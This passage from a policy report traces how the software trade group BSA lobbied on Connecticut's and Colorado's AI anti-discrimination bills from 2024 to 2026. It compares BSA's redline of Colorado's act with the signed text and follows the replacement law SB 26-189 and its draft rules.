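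Workday supported the bill's framework but thought the definition of "substantial factor" would cover some low-risk tools. The committee's version excluded an AI output if a person had meaningfully considered the data and had the authority to change the result. This was similar to the distinction Workday had drawn in 2024. Hospitals and a medical device association also wanted exemptions where humans reviewed decisions, so Workday was not the only possible source of the exception.

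The bill lost its main protections against discrimination on 14 May, the day of the Senate vote. That morning, Maroney announced a rewrite that encouraged companies to prevent discrimination instead of requiring them to, and would have shielded them from punitive damages if they followed a recognized framework for responsible AI. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* reports that this was still too contentious, and that Maroney removed the two sections on algorithmic discrimination that night to win Republican support. The Senate passed the remaining bill 32 to 4.

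OLR (2025) lists the amendment's deletions, including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments, risk management programs, and the separate provisions for developers, integrators and deployers. People would still have received notice before a high-risk system helped decide their case, and an explanation if the decision went against them. They could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data.

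The compromise removed the parts of the bill that BSA had most clearly supported and kept consumer rights, which BSA had wanted Colorado to clarify. The final 2025 text is therefore hard to attribute to BSA's lobbying. Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat who had worked on the issue with Maroney, objected to the compromise. Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill* quotes him: "We walked back off the protections we had." Maroney apologized to him on the Senate floor and told Pluribus News that he was disappointed not to have built a bigger coalition.

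Removing the impact assessments had won over most Senate Republicans. Lamont called the changes constructive but did not commit to signing the bill. House Speaker Matt Ritter said he tended to agree with the governor that Connecticut was too small to go first. The House never voted on the bill, and Senate Democrats again blamed a veto threat.

### What SB 5 kept

In 2026 Maroney succeeded with SB 5, which mostly addresses particular uses of AI, including chatbots and employment decisions, and largely avoids the broad duties on businesses that had stalled the earlier bills. CT Mirror reports that it also absorbed parts of two bills backed by Lamont, on children's use of social media and on a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which companies can test new products under state supervision. The Senate passed SB 5 in April, again by 32 votes to 4, and the House followed on 1 May. Lamont signed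 it on 27 May, according to Proskauer Rose's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, or on 29 May, according to Marmor and colleagues.

The test for employment software is the part of SB 2 that most clearly remains in SB 5. CBIA's *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* explains that SB 5 covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a substantial factor in an employment decision or "materially influences" one. Résumé screeners could easily qualify. This test is much broader than the controlling-factor clause of 2024, but employers have lighter duties under SB 5, which requires disclosure but no impact assessment. SB 5's employment rules also do not cover AI decisions about loans, housing or insurance, which the 2024 version of SB 2 would have covered.

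BSA does not appear to have published a position on SB 5 or on the reduced version of SB 2 that the Senate passed in May 2025.

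## What BSA sought as Colorado amended, delayed and replaced its law

On 8 May 2024, the day SB 2 died in Connecticut, BSA gave Colorado's bill qualified approval. In *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (2024), it praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses and called impact assessments and risk management programs "meaningful tools". It objected that parts of the bill did not reflect the different roles of the companies that build, adapt, sell and use an AI system. BSA hoped the attorney general's rules would improve this.

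Other trade groups were less happy. On 24 May, a week after Governor Polis signed the bill, 16 organizations sent him a joint letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They included TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the State Privacy and Security Coalition, but not BSA. The groups asked for amendments and for a task force to hear their concerns. They complained that the bill had passed the legislature in under four weeks, and that Colorado companies often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would appear in their own bill a week or two later. They also thought the attorney general's broad power to write rules made the law more uncertain, whereas BSA hoped those rules would help.

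BSA may have had other reasons for not signing, but its own statement was clearly friendlier to the law.

### The December 2024 redline

On 18 December 2024, BSA turned its objections into proposed changes to the act's text. Its redline, which the Colorado General Assembly published, keeps the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk management programs. It also keeps people's rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal, even though BSA had asked for clarification of consumer rights that September. Most of the changes are to definitions and would have taken many systems and companies out of the law altogether. The table compares the changes with the act as passed.

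| Term or duty | Signed act | BSA's redline |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | Makes a consequential decision, or is a substantial factor in one, when deployed | Has a design or substantial modification specifically intended for making a consequential decision |
| Developer | Develops or substantially modifies an AI system | Makes a system publicly available in Colorado, and either designed it to be high-risk, substantially modified a high-risk system, or turned another system into one |
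| Substantial factor | Helps make a decision and is capable of altering the outcome | Alters the outcome |
| Substantial modification | Any deliberate change that creates a new, foreseeable discrimination risk | A new purpose that makes a system high-risk, or a change to a high-risk system's core capabilities that materially increases the risk |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Deleted |

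The redline's most important change is to the definition of "high-risk." It replaces the signed act's test, which is what a system does in use, with what somebody designed or modified the system to do. BSA also removed "substantial factor" from the definition, so a vendor could argue that its résumé screener was designed to advise recruiters rather than make decisions. Scherer had warned Connecticut about much the same argument when the state's bill used the controlling-factor test.

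The narrower meaning of "substantial factor" would therefore have had less effect than it seems to, because the term would matter mainly for the notices deployers give to consumers. The redline also appears to keep a clause that counts any AI recommendation "used as a basis" for a decision as a substantial factor. That clause is hard to reconcile with a requirement that the output alter the outcome.

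BSA also narrowed "consequential decision" by adding that the decision must affect a person's eligibility. Albright had drawn the same distinction in Connecticut when he objected to covering software that schedules doctors' appointments.

Deleting the reports would also have ended a developer's duty to warn all known deployers. If a vendor learned that its screening tool had discriminated at one employer, the redline would not have expressly required it to alert the others, though its documentation would still have had to cover known risks. The attorney general could still have demanded a company's assessments and records, but would first have needed some reason to ask.

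Two smaller deletions by BSA would have removed developers' duties to explain how a person should monitor a system that contributes to a decision and to update their public descriptions within 90 days of a substantial modification. BSA also added a rule that would have made a deployer responsible only for the risk it introduces and the information it holds. The same limit would have applied to a company that became a developer by modifying a high-risk system.

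### A general-purpose tool in hiring

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose AI assistant to rank job applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking before deciding whom to interview. The assistant's maker designed it to write and summarize text and has never marketed it for hiring.

Under the signed act, the assistant is high-risk because its ranking is a substantial factor in the decision. The employer is a deployer, so it must notify applicants and give those it rejects an explanation and a chance to appeal. Unless the small-business exemption applies, it must also complete an impact assessment and run a risk management program. The maker is a developer and must give the employer documentation, although its duty of reasonable care probably doesn't extend to a use it neither intended nor agreed to. BSA had a reasonable complaint, because a company can't document the risks of a use it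 doesn't know about.

Under the redline, the maker would have no duties in this case, because it did not design the assistant to be high-risk. The employer's duties would depend on how it used the tool:

- **The assistant chooses whom to reject.** The employer has given the assistant a new purpose, which makes it high-risk, so the employer has a deployer's duties. But the employer probably isn't a developer, because it does not make the system publicly available. There may be no developer at all.
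- **The assistant only ranks applicants for the recruiter.** The employer can argue that the assistant's purpose is to advise, not to make a decision. If that is right, the system isn't high-risk, and neither company owes the applicants anything under the act's rules for high-risk systems.

In the first case, the employer would have to write an impact assessment without any right to information from the maker about the assistant's training data or known limitations. The employer could probably still comply, because an assessment need only contain what the deployer reasonably knows or can obtain. But the assessment might contain very little about why the assistant ranks people as it does.

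The redline would have worked better for software that a vendor designs and sells to select applicants, where both the vendor and the employer would have had duties. The redline is weakest for tools that employers adapt for themselves and tools that leave the final choice to a person.

### The failed negotiations of 2025

Legislators could not agree on any amendments in 2025. A bill in the regular session, which followed recommendations from the state's task force, would have changed and postponed the act. It failed amid disagreements among industry, consumer and labor advocates, and lawmakers, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2025).

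Polis then put the AI act on the agenda of a special session that began on 21 August. KUNC (2025) reported that the session's main purpose was to close a $750 million gap in the state budget. Polis had already asked legislators to simplify the act's "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, according to the law firm Littler.

The law firm Reed Smith (2025) counted four competing proposals in the special session. Mondaq, a legal publisher, describes one that would have delayed enforcement until August 2027 and exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. Another proposal would have stated that using AI does not excuse illegal discrimination. According to Tech Policy Press, the main contest was between House Bill 1008, which industry supported, and Senator Rodriguez's Senate Bill 4, which consumer advocates supported.

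Rodriguez announced a deal on the Sunday night of the session. According to the Alamosa Citizen, the deal would have simplified the disclosure rules, let people correct information about themselves, and changed developers' and deployers' liability. Technology companies would not accept it. Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored Senate Bill 4, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that big technology companies "do not want any liability".

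Rodriguez then replaced his thirteen-page rewrite with a change to the act's start date, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Polis signed the bill on 28 August, moving the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

In *Extension of CO AI Act Can Yield More Workable Law* (2025), BSA's policy director, Meghan Pensyl, called the delay "a constructive step" and said the proposed deal "fell short". She did not say which terms were inadequate, but the liability provision is the most likely, since BSA strongly objected to developer liability the following year.

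Opponents of the delay thought industry had abandoned a fair compromise. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) quotes one critic who said that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had reached an agreement, but the technology industry had decided it would rather go back to the 2024 act. Titone withdrew her sponsorship and urged colleagues to vote no. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said Coloradans should not have to wait to learn how "opaque algorithms" were affecting their lives, though his organization was willing to discuss changes to the law.

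Business Law Today took a calmer view, noting that the delay left the act's substance intact. That was true in August 2025, but the delay also gave industry another legislative session to seek a weaker law, and the 2024 act never took effect.

#### The "opposition campaign"

StateScoop's *Colorado legislature approves delaying state AI act by five months* (2025) reports that either BSA or its members (the sentence is ambiguous) started an "opposition campaign" in February, after a bill was introduced. It isn't clear which bill. February doesn't fit the 2024 act, which went through the legislature in under four weeks that spring, or the special session's bills, which date from August.

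BSA's public record doesn't support the description either. BSA had praised parts of the act in May and September 2024, and its redline kept the main duties while greatly reducing their reach. It lobbied to narrow the law, but does not appear to have called publicly for the act's defeat or repeal. BSA did repost the StateScoop passage containing the remark on its own website, under the headline *BSA Applauds Colorado's Decision to Delay AI Act Enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2025). The repost is an excerpt with a link, so it is weak evidence that BSA accepted the description.

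### The replacement law

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 also criticized the Colorado act as excessive regulation. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged the act in federal court, and the Justice Department intervened in support of the company, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

Polis had meanwhile set up a working group to rewrite the law. Reed Smith (2026) reports that supporters described six months of negotiations and warned that major amendments would undo the compromise. Legislators introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May, twelve days before the session ended. PYMNTS reports that Rodriguez said the bill was in "98%" agreement with the group's proposal. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it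 on 14 May.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, risk management programs, impact assessments and mandatory reports of discrimination. It also replaces the term "high-risk AI system" with "covered automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Material influence under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires output that is more than a trivial factor in the decision and that affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

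Consumers keep several protections. A deployer must give notice before it uses the technology in a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but the deployer must offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must still describe their systems' intended uses, training data and known limitations to deployers. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

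An employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose assistant would therefore still have to give them notice and an explanation, but would not have to assess the assistant for discrimination beforehand. The assistant's maker would not have to give the employer documentation unless it had marketed, configured, sold or licensed the assistant for such decisions.

#### BSA's objections

BSA opposed parts of the bill as soon as it appeared. In *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), dated 4 May, Albright said the bill would broaden the law's scope and disrupt contracts between developers and deployers. Two days later, Pensyl set out the objections more fully in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a letter to the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee.

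BSA welcomed the lighter disclosure rules for developers and the end of required disclosures to the attorney general. Its main complaint was that the bill could make developers liable under the state's anti-discrimination law. BSA again argued that developers often can't see how their customers make decisions.

BSA preferred laws that give each company clear obligations and hold it liable for failing to meet them. It spoke favorably of a duty of care, especially one paired with "a specific list of actions" that companies could take to satisfy it. Courts already apply such duties to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, and the standard can adapt as technology changes. BSA's position went further than Espinel's request to Congress and was close to the approach of the 2024 act, which Colorado was then abandoning.

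BSA had been urging governments for years to require impact assessments and risk management programs, but its letter does not mention them or ask the committee to put them back.

The final law limits developers' liability in ways that partly answer BSA's argument. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as the developer had intended, marketed or agreed, and the technology materially influenced the unlawful decision. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer might still have to defend a lawsuit over a decision it never saw. But if only employers were liable, an employer could have to pay for a flaw in a model that only the developer could examine.

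The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination. This is probably what BSA meant by disrupting contracts. Without such a rule, a vendor with more bargaining power could pass all the risk to its customers.

#### What BSA got

SB 26-189 makes several changes BSA had sought since 2024. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general. A developer's disclosure duties now depend on the uses for which it marketed or sold the technology, which is close to the idea behind the redline. The requirement that an output affect the outcome resembles BSA's version of "substantial factor". The definition of a consequential decision now generally excludes "routine scheduling", which addresses the kind of example Albright had raised in Connecticut.

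BSA lost on other points. The final text includes developer liability and the ban on shifting it by contract. The definition of a consequential decision covers "access to" services as well as eligibility for them, and whether a technology is covered still depends on how someone uses it.

The legislature amended the bill between 5 and 8 May, while BSA was lobbying, but the timing alone doesn't show that BSA caused any of the changes. The provisions BSA welcomed on 6 May were already in the bill.

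### The fight over the rules

The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, when the law is due to take effect. He may also clarify "materially influence", which gave BSA another chance to narrow the law.

On 13 July, in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), BSA said it supported the law's overall goals but asked for rules under which a customer's use of a general-purpose tool would not make its maker a developer. The request matters less in practice than it would have under the 2024 act, because the new law already limits such a maker's disclosure duties and liability.

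BSA's request on "materially influence" could matter much more. BSA wanted the term to cover only outputs that a company relies on and that alter the outcome, so ranking or scoring people would not be enough by itself. That is a fair reading of the law's two conditions. But BSA also asked Colorado to align the term with California's rules, which cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Under that test, an employer could argue that the law does not cover a screening tool whenever a recruiter makes the final choice, even if the tool's ranking usually determines who gets an interview.

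The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August. The draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, according to Byte Back (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the attorney general also asked the public to choose between two tests of material influence. An interim draft followed on 6 October.

According to comments from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026), the interim draft would presume that an output materially influenced a decision about a person if the output concerns that person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision is consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

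If a screener ranks an applicant near the bottom and a recruiter who has seen the ranking rejects her, the employer would have to show that the ranking did not influence the decision. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter might have reached the same conclusion without it. That will sometimes be true, but it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence, because the employer has the records of how the recruiter decided and the applicant and the attorney general usually don't. The presumption is much broader than the reading BSA requested in July.

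The rules were still in draft when the attorney general's office held its hearing on 26 October. The office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber considers this too vague for businesses to rely on. xAI's lawsuit could also delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).
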